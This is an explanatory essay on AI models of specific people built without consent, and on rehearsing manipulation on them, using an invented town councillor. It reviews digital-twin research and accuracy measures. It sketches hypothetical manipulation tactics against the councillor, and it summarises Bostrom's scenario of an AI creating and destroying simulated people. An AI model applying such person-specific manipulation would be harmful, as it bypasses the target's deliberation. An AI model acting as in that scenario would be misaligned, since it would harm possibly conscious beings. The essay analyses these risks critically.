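# AI models of specific people built without their consent, and their use for manipulation

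## What does it mean to model a person in order to manipulate them?

A person-specific model is a computer model that uses data about one individual to imitate them or predict what they would say or do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easy to try to build one of anybody with enough public writing, with or without their knowledge. Someone who wants to manipulate a person into giving them something could test many approaches on the model first, then use only the most promising one on the person.

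In an invented example, Joan Pruitt has sat on a town council for ten years and in that time has written about four thousand public posts. They cover potholes, school budgets, the hardware shop her father ran until it closed, and a fellow councillor she can't stand. A property company wants the council to rezone a disused mill. The other six members are evenly split, and Pruitt has not said how she will vote. Somebody at the company downloads her posts and sets up a language model to answer as she would.

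Pruitt is the target here, and the company is the operator. She hasn't agreed to any of this and will probably never hear of it, which makes the model a shadow twin. The term comes from *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026), which uses it for a model of someone's thinking that others make without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The model only has to be right about Pruitt often enough to be useful. It isn't part of her mind, and nothing below assumes that it is conscious.

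### How a language model comes to resemble one person

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers. Developers feed it text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and after each token the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, a process called pretraining.

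Pretraining favours whatever helps a model work out who is writing and how that sort of person would continue, even though nothing in the procedure refers to people. People wrote the training text, and the words "Last night the council voted to" continue quite differently in a property developer's press release than in an angry neighbour's post. The model has to pick up that difference to give good probabilities for the next word. AI developers later train the model to answer in the voice of a helpful assistant, but users can still ask it to write in another voice.

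The company can fit such a model to Pruitt in four ways, which it can combine. The simplest is to put her name in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers, and rely on pretraining. If the training text included enough by or about her, the model already links her name to certain views and habits, which is likely for a senator and much less likely for a town councillor. Someone can also add a description of her to the prompt. This works for anybody, but the result reflects the describer's view of her. With retrieval, a search program finds which of the four thousand posts are closest in meaning to each new question and adds them to the prompt. With fine-tuning, the company continues the training on Pruitt's posts alone, which shifts the model's numerical parameters towards her way of writing, so the prompt no longer has to supply it.

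*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much some of these steps improve the likeness, though its subjects, 100 members of Congress, are far better known. It had a small open model, Meta's LLaMa-3-8B-Instruct, complete real posts from their opening words, then used a simple classifier to try to separate 100 machine posts per member from 100 real ones. The score runs from 0, where the classifier does no better than guessing, to 1, where it is always right, so a lower score means a closer likeness. The averages are below, with one congressman, Morgan Griffith, for comparison.

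| What the model received | Average of 100 members | Morgan Griffith |
|---|---|---|
| A generic instruction | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| The member's name | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| The name and one similar old post | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| No model: real posts against other real posts | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Giving the model only a person's name did little to improve its imitation, even for members of Congress. Most of the improvement came from adding one of the person's old posts. For 16 of the 100 members, the classifier was no better at telling the machine's posts from the member's than at telling apart two batches of the member's own posts.

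The property company should be cautious about relying on this result. Helm and colleagues' search program picked the old post closest to the real post the model was supposed to produce, which gave the model a hint. Nobody has that hint for Pruitt, because she hasn't reacted to the mill scheme yet. The classifier also worked from a numerical summary of what each post was about. A model can match a person's posts in general and still be wrong about her answer to a new proposal.

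Helm and colleagues did no fine-tuning. The clearest early success in training a model on one person's record came in chess, where researchers have built models of individual players from their past games. By 2022 these models were accurate enough to identify the player, given a moderate number of games. Chess is a favorable case because the record of a player's moves is perfect and the legal moves are few.

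### Who is who

The chess work also produced the most useful vocabulary for the subject. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from a specific person's data in some domain and aims to predict and simulate that person in new situations there. A mimetic model of Pruitt has to produce the post she would write about a mill she has never mentioned, so a program that only replays her old posts doesn't qualify.

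A model of a person involves four roles. The target is the person whose behaviour the model simulates, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and the interactor deals with it directly, by talking to it, playing against it or just watching. One party can hold several roles. For example, a man who builds a model of himself to answer his email is the target, creator and operator, so consent is largely not an issue.

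In Pruitt's case, different parties fill the roles, and Pruitt herself never uses the model. The creator might be a software firm that sells models of councillors to any buyer. The operator is the property company. The interactor is its lobbyist, who types questions to the model, or another program that does this for him. McIlroy-Young and colleagues similarly imagine a chess player who sets a superhuman engine against a model of an upcoming opponent to find weaknesses that no human would think to test for.

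### Passing for Pruitt and practising on Pruitt

The company could use its model to impersonate Pruitt, by having it write to residents in her name and announce that she backs the mill scheme. It could also use the model privately for rehearsal, which is the subject here, by letting the lobbyist talk to it all week before he asks Pruitt out for coffee.

Impersonation deceives third parties with a forged message, which Pruitt can disown and an expert can examine. Deepfakes, fabricated videos and recordings that imitate a person's face or voice, are the familiar example. Rehearsal involves no forgery, because Pruitt meets a real lobbyist who says things he is willing to put his name to. A rule requiring labels on AI-generated messages would therefore not protect her.

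Bonagiri and colleagues make the same distinction using two invented people. Maya, a designer, buys an AI version of herself that answers messages and attends meetings in her place, and it commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. Diego is a patient with depression. His clinic tests possible interventions on a model of him before trying them on him, to learn, for example, whether a blunt message about avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame. Diego never uses the system himself. Because the clinic means well, this kind of rehearsal isn't inherently manipulative, but an insurer or a political campaign could use the same model to answer the same questions for worse reasons.

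A model also needs different abilities to pass for someone than to predict them. In *Mimetic models*, an article for general readers, McIlroy-Young describes an experiment with a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-3 with his permission. Survey participants tried to pick Dennett's real answer from a set that also included four by the model. They were right 1.2 times out of 5 on average, hardly better than chance, and experts on his work were right about half the time. So the chatbot could pass for Dennett among strangers. But the experiment didn't test whether it could predict which argument would change Dennett's mind, which is what a rehearsal model needs to do, even if it writes clumsily.

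Predicting what the target will do if left alone isn't enough either. Helm and colleagues used their models' posts to forecast roll-call votes and were right 87% of the time on average. The company could use a forecast like that to learn whether it has a problem with Pruitt, but the lobbyist still wouldn't know what to say.

Rehearsing a message on a model of a specific person differs from ordinary personalization because it lets the manipulator test the message before sending it. Cambridge Analytica, the political advertising firm at the centre of a 2018 scandal, claimed to have a model that could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. But as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Online Manipulation*, compiling such profiles is different from working out which message fits each one. An advertiser with only a profile still has to guess. A person-specific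 model promises to reduce the guesswork by showing how the person might reply, though how useful that reply is depends on the quality of the model.

Some operators do model people who never agreed to it. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report, describes a tool that lets the agency's analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool's stated purpose is to predict how leaders will behave, and the report doesn't mention practising ways to manipulate them. But such a tool could easily be used for rehearsal too. In May 2024 the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* suggested that officials might practise a negotiation on avatars of their counterparts, though it acknowledged that the technology "may be far off". By then the CIA had been developing its chatbot for more than a year.

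Florida congresswoman Kat Cammack has made a stronger claim, alleging that the Chinese government runs digital twins of every member of Congress to manipulate American politics, but she offered no evidence. In the opinion piece *Has China cloned your congressman?*, Garely predicts that somebody will build such models anyway, but concedes a weakness that also applies to Pruitt: a model that learns from public statements reproduces the version of a politician that she and her advisers chose to show.

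### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

The lobbyist will try to influence Pruitt with or without a model. That is his job, and there is usually nothing wrong with it. Susser and colleagues classify forms of influence by how they affect the other person's power to decide.

Persuasion does not interfere with that power. The lobbyist gives Pruitt reasons she can weigh, such as a sound traffic study, or openly offers something she can refuse, such as a playground on the site. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, as when the lobbyist threatens that the company will ruin her brother's business unless she votes yes. Pruitt understands what is happening and could explain afterwards why she gave in. Deception gives her a false belief, for instance through an invented poll in which 70% of her ward supports the scheme.

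Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose the rehearsals show that the simulated Pruitt softens whenever closed shops come up. The company finds an old customer of her father's and arranges for him to run into her the evening before the vote. He reminisces about the street as it was when the mill was still running, and everything he says is true. Pruitt votes yes the next day, in a mood she couldn't explain. Deception is one kind of manipulation on this account, but manipulation doesn't require it.

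Not everyone accepts that manipulation has to be hidden. The philosopher Anne Barnhill counts a blatant guilt trip as manipulative, and Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to drink in order to beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that if a person recognizes the pressure and cannot resist it, they have been coerced, and if they can resist but don't, they have acted on bad reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects instead that nobody can say how much must be disclosed, such as whether a government has to explain the psychology behind the pictures on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues reply that an influence is hidden when it defeats assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers understand roughly why the pictures are there, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid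 for them.

This dispute matters in practice when an operator can rehearse on a model. Suppose the lobbyist tries five hundred honest arguments on it, finds that the traffic study works best, and presents it to Pruitt over coffee. She doesn't know about the search that selected the argument, and assumes, as people do, that he is simply making his case. In a similar example, Susser and colleagues conclude that your friends manipulate you if they secretly plot to keep you from drinking and post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them. By that standard, presenting the traffic study might be manipulation too, and so might using nearly anything else that an operator has rehearsed in private.

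Defining manipulation by the secrecy of the preparation is too broad to be very useful, because it doesn't distinguish an operator who found a good reason from one who found a vulnerability. It makes more sense to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's deliberation instead of giving her reasons. Manipulation is often hidden, but a guilt trip counts even when Pruitt sees it coming. The traffic study is still persuasion, although she might object to the five hundred drafts. However, a search for whatever gets a yes does not inherently favor reasons over vulnerabilities.

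*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes biases that nearly everyone shares, such as the pull of the first number mentioned in a negotiation, from the fears, hopes and circumstances of a particular person. A lobbyist can learn about the shared biases from a popular book and exploit them without a model of the target. The closed hardware shop is specific to Pruitt, and a model of her is worth building only if it reveals details like that.

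How much Pruitt has to fear therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether the company has an emulation of her, meaning a model that predicts her responses in new situations better than knowing how similar people respond would allow, or only a model of a plausible small-town councillor with her name attached. The second is whether practising on the model wins votes that a competent lobbyist who had spent an afternoon reading her old posts would have lost. The third is which design choices, by the people who build such models and the people who sell access to them, raise or lower the risk.

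## When does a model trained on many people become an emulation of one?

Most of what the property company's model of Joan Pruitt learned came from text by millions of other people, and her four thousand posts are a tiny addition. To count as an emulation of her, the model has to predict her better than one could from knowledge of similar councillors. Researchers have defined this kind of model in at least three ways, without specifying how much better its predictions must be.

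### Three definitions

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means reproducing the low-level workings of one machine in software on another. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied it to people in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They were planning for a future technology that would scan a particular brain in detail and run a software copy of it. In their terms, a simulation reproduces only a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes.

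Their formal version is short. Write x(t) for the state of a system at time t, I for its inputs and O for its outputs. The system follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A copy with its own rules, F and G, simulates the system if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is the same rule as the system's f, apart from how the states are labelled. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so a copy would soon drift from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a copy that stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

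No language model meets this standard. Nobody has scanned Pruitt's brain, and the calculations inside the company's model don't copy anything in it. But one of Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria is useful even for cruder models, because it compares the copy with other people instead of requiring a perfect match. An "individual brain emulation" has to be more similar in its activity to the original brain than any other brain is.

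In 2022, McIlroy-Young and colleagues defined a mimetic model as individual (it targets one person, not people in aggregate), generative (it produces new behaviour) and interactive (it responds to other people or to new surroundings). The definition sets no requirements for how the model works internally. It excludes film recommenders, which only predict what a user will pick, and typical deepfakes, which play back a fixed performance. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call ordinary personalization "a type of mirror image" of mimetic modelling. A personalized system works out the best way to respond to a person, whereas a mimetic model responds as that person.

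This definition is weak because it depends on what the model's makers intend. An algorithm trained on Pruitt's data to predict her is a mimetic model even if it predicts her badly. McIlroy-Young and colleagues treat fidelity separately, as a matter of degree, and describe a low-fidelity model as more of a caricature.

Bonagiri and colleagues define a cognitive digital twin by four components. It is person-specific, and typically dynamic, which means that it updates as the person changes. It is cognitive, so it covers things like beliefs, goals, emotions and vulnerability to persuasion. And it has operational consequences, because somebody acts on its output. That last component is an odd way to define a likeness, because the same file would be a twin while a lobbyist relied on it and stop being one when he lost interest. It makes more sense as part of a rule for when regulation should apply,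 which is what Bonagiri and colleagues want. They also want the rule to cover one-off snapshots and models that rest on data about similar people, as long as someone applies them to a specific person.

Whether the company can learn anything about Pruitt from its model depends mainly on whether the model represents her accurately, which has to be tested through its behaviour. How the model works inside, what the software firm intended and who relies on it matter little. A reasonable test has four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree: individuation, success in new situations, correct response to changed circumstances, and breadth of domain.

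### Individuation, and a score that hides it

Individuation is the model's accuracy when given the target's data minus its accuracy when given a demographically matched person's data. To measure it for Pruitt, the company would build two versions of the model, one with her posts and one with the posts of a councillor of the same age, sex and party in a similar town. It would then compare how accurately each version predicts Pruitt's real answers, and the difference would be the accuracy that comes from data about Pruitt herself.

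The matching is important because if the replacement were a student activist from a big city, accuracy would fall just from losing information about Pruitt's generation and politics, and the company would mistake the drop for evidence that the model had captured Pruitt as an individual. *PRIME* (2025), which describes a method for personalizing language models, ran a swap of this kind on active users of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. It replaced each user's profile and the matching fine-tuned part of the model with those of another user, at several levels of similarity in posting history. All its accuracy measures dropped, even when the replacement was the most similar user available. This is good evidence of some individuation, at least on that forum.

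People contradict themselves when they answer the same survey twice, so it seems unfair to expect a model to match them perfectly. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had them take a set of surveys twice, two weeks apart. They gave each person's interview transcript to a language model, which answered the surveys in that person's place. Their main measure, normalized accuracy, is the model's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest consistency. On questions about social attitudes, the models matched 68.85% of the participants' answers and the participants matched 81.25% of their own, for a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

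A score of 0.85 doesn't mean that a model is 85% of the way to being the person, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80% of people give the majority answer to each yes-or-no question in a survey. Pruitt is typical, so she gives the majority answer to 80% of the questions. When a pollster asks her the same questions a month later, she repeats 90% of her own answers.

Now take a model that ignores its data and always gives the majority answer. It is right about Pruitt 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89. With the other councillor's data it is still right 80% of the time, so its individuation is zero. It would give identical answers for Pruitt and for the fellow councillor she can't stand. The table compares it with two other invented models, on the assumption that Pruitt and the matched councillor agree on 74% of the questions. (Two people picked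 at random would agree on 68%, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2.)

| Invented model | Accuracy with Pruitt's data | Accuracy with the matched councillor's data | Normalized accuracy | Individuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 80% | 80% | 0.89 | 0 points |
| Repeats the old survey answers in its data | 90% | 74% | 1.00 | 16 points |
| Makes clumsy use of the person's posts | 78% | 72% | 0.87 | 6 points |

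Normalized accuracy also overstates how well a model predicts someone whose answers change. The model that always gives the majority answer contains no facts about Pruitt, but if she repeated only 75% of her answers, it would score 0.80 / 0.75, or 1.07. It would seem to predict her answers better than she does.

The clumsy model in the last row, by contrast, has picked up something real about Pruitt but is still less accurate than assuming that she agrees with everybody else. This happens in practice. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, checked four public datasets in which language models had predicted real people's answers. In one of them, they reassigned each participant's predictions to somebody else ten thousand times, and the models' small ability to explain differences between people almost disappeared, which shows that the models had used the personal data. But in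 all four datasets, a predictor that always gave the other participants' average answer was more accurate. In the dataset closest to the Pruitt example, that predictor reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, and the language model reached 89.0%.

A test of individuation therefore also needs to compare the model with the majority or average answer. Researchers seldom do this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents, and found only six that compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported the average answer as a baseline. Park and colleagues did compare their models with versions that had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology. Those versions scored 0.71, so the interviews had improved the predictions.

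People differ from the average in stable ways that a better model could learn. Ahn and colleagues looked at 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and measured how far each answer departed from the average answer to that question. About 61% of the variation in those departures was stable, and the rest was noise. Only about a tenth of the stable part came from people who generally answer higher or lower than others. The remainder was specific to particular questions, as when somebody likes jazz and dislikes cilantro. A description of Pruitt's general character would leave out most of this. The company would need data related to the question it wants to ask, and for a question about a disused mill, that probably means the posts about her father's shop.

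### New situations, changed circumstances and breadth

The model that repeats old answers scores best in the table, but it's useless to the lobbyist because it has no old answer about the mill to repeat. An emulation has to succeed on questions where her answers are neither known to its builders nor included in its training data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) includes this requirement in the purpose of a digital twin, which starts from one person's real responses and has to answer new questions as that person would.

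A model can seem accurate if it is tested only on studies it trained on. One model that Ahn and colleagues tested was trained on the participants' answers in 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies it hadn't trained on.

Responding correctly to changed circumstances is harder still. Suppose the model correctly predicts that Pruitt opposes the mill scheme today. Next week the primary school beside the mill loses its funding, or a colleague she dislikes also comes out against the scheme. An emulation should shift its answer when Pruitt would, in the same direction and by about as much. This requirement matters most for manipulation, because a manipulator is trying to change the circumstances and needs to know how the target will respond.

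A model can predict someone's behaviour correctly for the wrong reason, and the mistake may not show until something changes. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a system that accurately predicts missed appointments because it has picked up on unreliable transport, but whose makers have labelled the cause as low motivation. If the clinic acts on that label and sends a patient encouraging messages, he will still miss appointments because his transport is no more reliable. A copy that meets Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, so it should also reproduce what happens when someone interferes with them. We can't assume the same of a language model that has learned to match past answers.

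The early evidence on this requirement is discouraging. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested how well language models could predict people's positions on a topic after those people had read comments about it. Giving the models a participant's demographics and personality scores did not consistently affect their accuracy, and in some conditions they were more accurate without this information. Two of the models did best with only the person's starting position, their familiarity with the topic and the comments. Demographics and personality scores are much less informative than ten years of posts, so a model of Pruitt might do better. But the result is a reason to doubt that a model that describes someone well will also predict what will change their mind.

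The simplest requirement is that the model cover a wide range of situations. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call this range the model's generality, and distinguish it from its modality, such as chess moves or text. Success in one area doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Park and colleagues' interviews made their models better at predicting survey answers, but no better at predicting how much money the same people would share or keep in economic games with real payments.

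The four requirements together have no natural pass mark. It makes most sense to call a model an emulation of someone *in a domain*, and to do so when it clearly distinguishes them from other people on new questions there, beats the majority answer, and changes its answers in the right direction when circumstances change. The company needs an emulation of Pruitt as a councillor in conversation, so the model doesn't have to predict her taste in films.

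### Hard cases

A general chatbot whose training text included everything a famous author published becomes a person-specific model when somebody asks it to answer as her. Having her books in the training text along with everyone else's isn't enough to make it an emulation of her. A tester can measure individuation by replacing her name in the prompt with a comparable author's. Finding a new situation to test is difficult because famous authors have given so many interviews that a seemingly new question may already have an answer in the training text, and recalling that answer looks the same as predicting it.

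Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, describe a more deliberate version of this case, a chatbot fine-tuned on Dennett's writings. Its success in passing for him is fair grounds for saying that it emulates Dennett answering philosophical questions, but not that it emulates him buying a house.

A copy of someone's writing style may convince strangers but not people who know the person. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a "personalized Turing test", which a copy passes if other people familiar with the person can't tell its responses from the real ones. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) tried something close to this with models built from one person's accumulated data. Five strangers picked the best simulated replies at least as often as the real ones. Seven acquaintances preferred the real replies to the best simulation by a statistically significant margin. The study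 was small, with only one target and seven acquaintances as judges, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models had captured the person's writing style without fully capturing the person.

A model that fooled the person's acquaintances could still get the person's decisions wrong. McIlroy-Young and colleagues use a looser standard, and say that one can view a program that rewrites material in an author's style as a special-purpose mimetic model. Both claims can be correct, because a program can imitate an author's style without reproducing the author's judgment.

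A chess model of one player produces no prose, and it may be the clearest emulation anyone has built. It matches the player's style closely enough to identify him. Almost every game brings new situations, and the circumstances change whenever the opponent moves. But the model covers only his moves, so it can't show how he would react to a rude remark between rounds, or whether he would accept a draw to catch an early train.

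In Bonagiri and colleagues' story, a clinic tries out treatments on a model of Diego, a depressed patient. If Diego's own records are incomplete, the clinic might fill the gap with data from similar patients. A model built only from such data is a model of "patients like Diego", and it has zero individuation because it contains none of Diego's data to swap out. It may still be right about him most of the time, but it goes wrong exactly where he differs from the others. Suppose family involvement helps most patients like him, but Diego says it would harm him. His objection is information the model lacks, and the clinic would be making a mistake if it overruled him because of the model's prediction.

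Even a model given Diego's complete file could still be mostly a model of patients like him. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins given hundreds of each person's own survey answers were no more accurate in new studies than twins given only demographic information (0.748 against 0.746), although they tracked differences between people somewhat better.

Finally, an ordinary chatbot can play the part of Pruitt. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that chatbots are always playing a part, even when the part is a helpful assistant. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object hasn't settled on one, and if the player makes it produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, a chatbot playing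 Pruitt can produce many versions of her that fit the conversation so far, rather than one with a settled view on the mill. Some of those versions will vote yes, so a single reply is weak evidence of what she would do.

A role can still amount to an emulation if the replies, taken together, meet the four requirements. A chatbot that has little information about a person tends to play the character description. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) concludes that giving a chatbot a list of someone's attributes works better for producing answers that fit the profile than for simulating individual people. It also cites an analysis of digital twins that were given up to 500 of a person's own answers. A few profile facts still predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the real people's. Real people keep departing from their profiles, as Pruitt might by being a fiscal conservative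 who will pay any amount for a library.

### Does it matter whether anyone is in there?

A model doesn't have to be an emulation of a person, or have any experiences, to help someone manipulate that person. Engineers can learn where a driver's head will hit the windscreen from a crash-test dummy that feels nothing. Similarly, the lobbyist only needs the model's replies to resemble Pruitt's closely enough to help him choose what to say to her.

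Karpus and Strasser ask whether a person could in some sense continue to exist in a digital replica. They start from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body, then rebuilds it elsewhere with every memory, belief and desire intact. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that the psychological connections continue. Those connections come in degrees, so Karpus and Strasser suggest that continued existence might too, and that a digital replica could extend someone's personhood without being the same person.

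That question is serious for somebody who wants to live on as a chatbot. Sandberg and Bostrom make it a criterion for the most demanding kind of emulation, one that the original person would have reason to care about as she cares about her own future. If Pruitt learned that the company would delete its model tomorrow, she would have no reason to fear for her life, though she would still have reason to worry about what the lobbyist had learned from it. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that their levels of emulation up to and including the personalized Turing test don't depend on strong metaphysical assumptions, and the four requirements here are less demanding than copying a brain.

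If the model could suffer, the lobbyist could wrong it as well as Pruitt. Bostrom discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "mind crime". He imagined an AI that creates huge numbers of detailed simulated people to improve its understanding of human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them once they are no longer useful. If those simulated people are conscious, the AI could do enormous harm even if it affected no one outside the computer.

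Rehearsal comes uncomfortably close to this. A lobbyist who tried five hundred approaches on a conscious emulation of Pruitt would have put somebody through five hundred conversations, perhaps including threats to her brother's business, and wiped her memory after each one. That would be wrong even if he never spoke to the real Pruitt. The real Pruitt's permission might not excuse it, because the emulation would be the one going through the conversations. Good intentions would also be a weaker defence. Diego's clinic tests a blunt message on the model to spare him the shame it might cause, but if the model can feel shame, the clinic has only moved the suffering from Diego to the model.

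Nobody can settle whether a model feels anything by talking to it. A good model of Pruitt will beg the lobbyist to stop if Pruitt would, whether or not it feels anything. The four requirements don't settle it either, because they concern only behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom treat producing real mental states as a separate level of success, which they say assumes that the same mental state can arise in different physical materials. If that assumption is right, and if consciousness depends on the internal causes of behaviour, a faithful copy of a brain is a much stronger candidate for suffering than a language model that has learned to match somebody's posts.

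## How closely can current models reproduce a particular person?

The lobbyist might want to know how Joan Pruitt would answer a survey question about the mill, how she would talk about it over coffee, or how she would vote on it. Researchers have mostly tested these three kinds of prediction in separate studies. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so a single accuracy figure for digital twins doesn't mean much.

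### Survey answers

The most often quoted figures come from Park and colleagues, who reported a normalized accuracy of 85% for models built from two-hour interviews and 71% for models given only demographic facts. That 14-point gap has varied across revisions of the study. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a version in which it was 9 points (83% against 74%).

The latest revision, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, repeats the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It leaves out 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, because a model could have looked up the answers there. The remaining 150 come from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

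| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A model given demographic facts scored only about one point higher than a program that gives everyone the most common answer. Adding interview and survey answers together raised the score by another twelve points, which brought it about two-thirds of the way from that program's score to people's own consistency. The normalized score exaggerates this gain, although the gain is real. The best model's normalized score is about 0.92, and giving everyone the most common answer already scores about 0.75.

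The gain also seems to come from information about the individual. Park and colleagues compared the answers of models of 200 participants with the participants' own answers and with those of a generic model that had no personal data. Models given demographic facts matched the person 61% of the time and the generic model 75%. Models given the interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64%.

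Part of this success is closer to looking up answers than predicting them. Even without the 27 questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Answers obtained this way would still be useful to an operator, but the method only works if the target has said something related to the question. Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

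The other large body of evidence starts from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. A model receives a person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 others, according to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026). The first twins built on this dataset looked about as good as Park and colleagues' models. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that their average accuracy was 71.7%, or 87.7% of people's test-retest consistency. But that first test did not compare the twins with models that used only demographic facts.

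Peng, Gui and colleagues compared people's answers with those of their AI twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The team preregistered the studies' 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, recording what it would measure before collecting the data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, then answered the same questions.

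| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. This is a generous measure, and even random answers score fairly well on it. Adding the personal answers to demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance.

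The correlation is more informative about individuals. It measures how consistently people who give higher answers than others have twins that also do, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The personal answers did raise the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. If the answers followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.20, the twins' answers would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

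### How both results can be true

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that the two studies calculated them differently. Park and colleagues measured, for each person, whether the model's answers rose and fell with that person's across many questions. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and measured whether the models gave higher answers for the people who had given higher answers themselves.

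The first calculation can produce a high number even if the model has no information about the individual. Suppose a survey asks Pruitt whether the town should keep its library and whether it should sell its only fire engine. Like nearly everyone else, she agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A model that always gives the average answer will do much the same, so its answers will correlate highly with hers. But it gives the same answers for every person in town, so the lobbyist can't use it to learn whether Pruitt supports any one proposal more strongly than her colleagues do.

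This doesn't explain why personal data improved *accuracy* so much more in one study than in the other. The most likely reason is the choice of questions. Park and colleagues' interview covered people's life stories and their views on society, which are close to the topics of the General Social Survey. Peng and colleagues used personality tests, puzzles and economic preferences to try to predict reactions to things like luxury goods and online privacy.

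Peng and colleagues tested whether a different kind of model could make better predictions from the same data. They trained a conventional statistical program on other participants' actual answers to each new question, which the twins didn't have. Even with training data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. A better language model might therefore improve the twins somewhat, but much of what determines a person's answer was either missing from those 500 questions or not in a form that either method could use.

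### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five ways the twins' answers differ systematically from people's. Park and colleagues tested for versions of all five in their rerun and got mixed results.

| Distortion | Twins with 500 survey answers | Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and were closer to a model with no personal data than to the person | Closer to the person than to a model with no personal data |
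| Stereotyping | Closer to a model with only demographic facts than to the person | Slightly closer to the person |
| Representation bias | More accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics | Gaps by education and income no larger than in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | More trusting of other people and more favourable to technology than the real participants | Almost no lean to the left or right |
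| Hyper-rationality | Better informed and more rational than the real participants | No improvement |

Hyper-rationality is the most important of these for manipulation, because Peng and colleagues' twins often lacked the weaknesses that a manipulator would exploit. When the twins did show a weakness, it could have been copied from published research. For instance, people tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a new one. An operator who searched such a model for vulnerabilities might find those described in psychology textbooks instead of the target's own.

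The property company also has only Pruitt's posts to work from, not a two-hour interview or her answers to 500 survey questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested a situation closer to this one by having models predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from text those people had written. In many configurations, the predictions stayed close to how people usually score, so low average error was misleading, as it is for a model that always gives the majority answer. GPT-4 did best, but it succeeded only on certain traits.

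### Conversation

None of these studies involved talking to the model. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that matching recorded answers is a narrow part of resembling someone and doesn't show whether people who know the target would accept the imitation in conversation.

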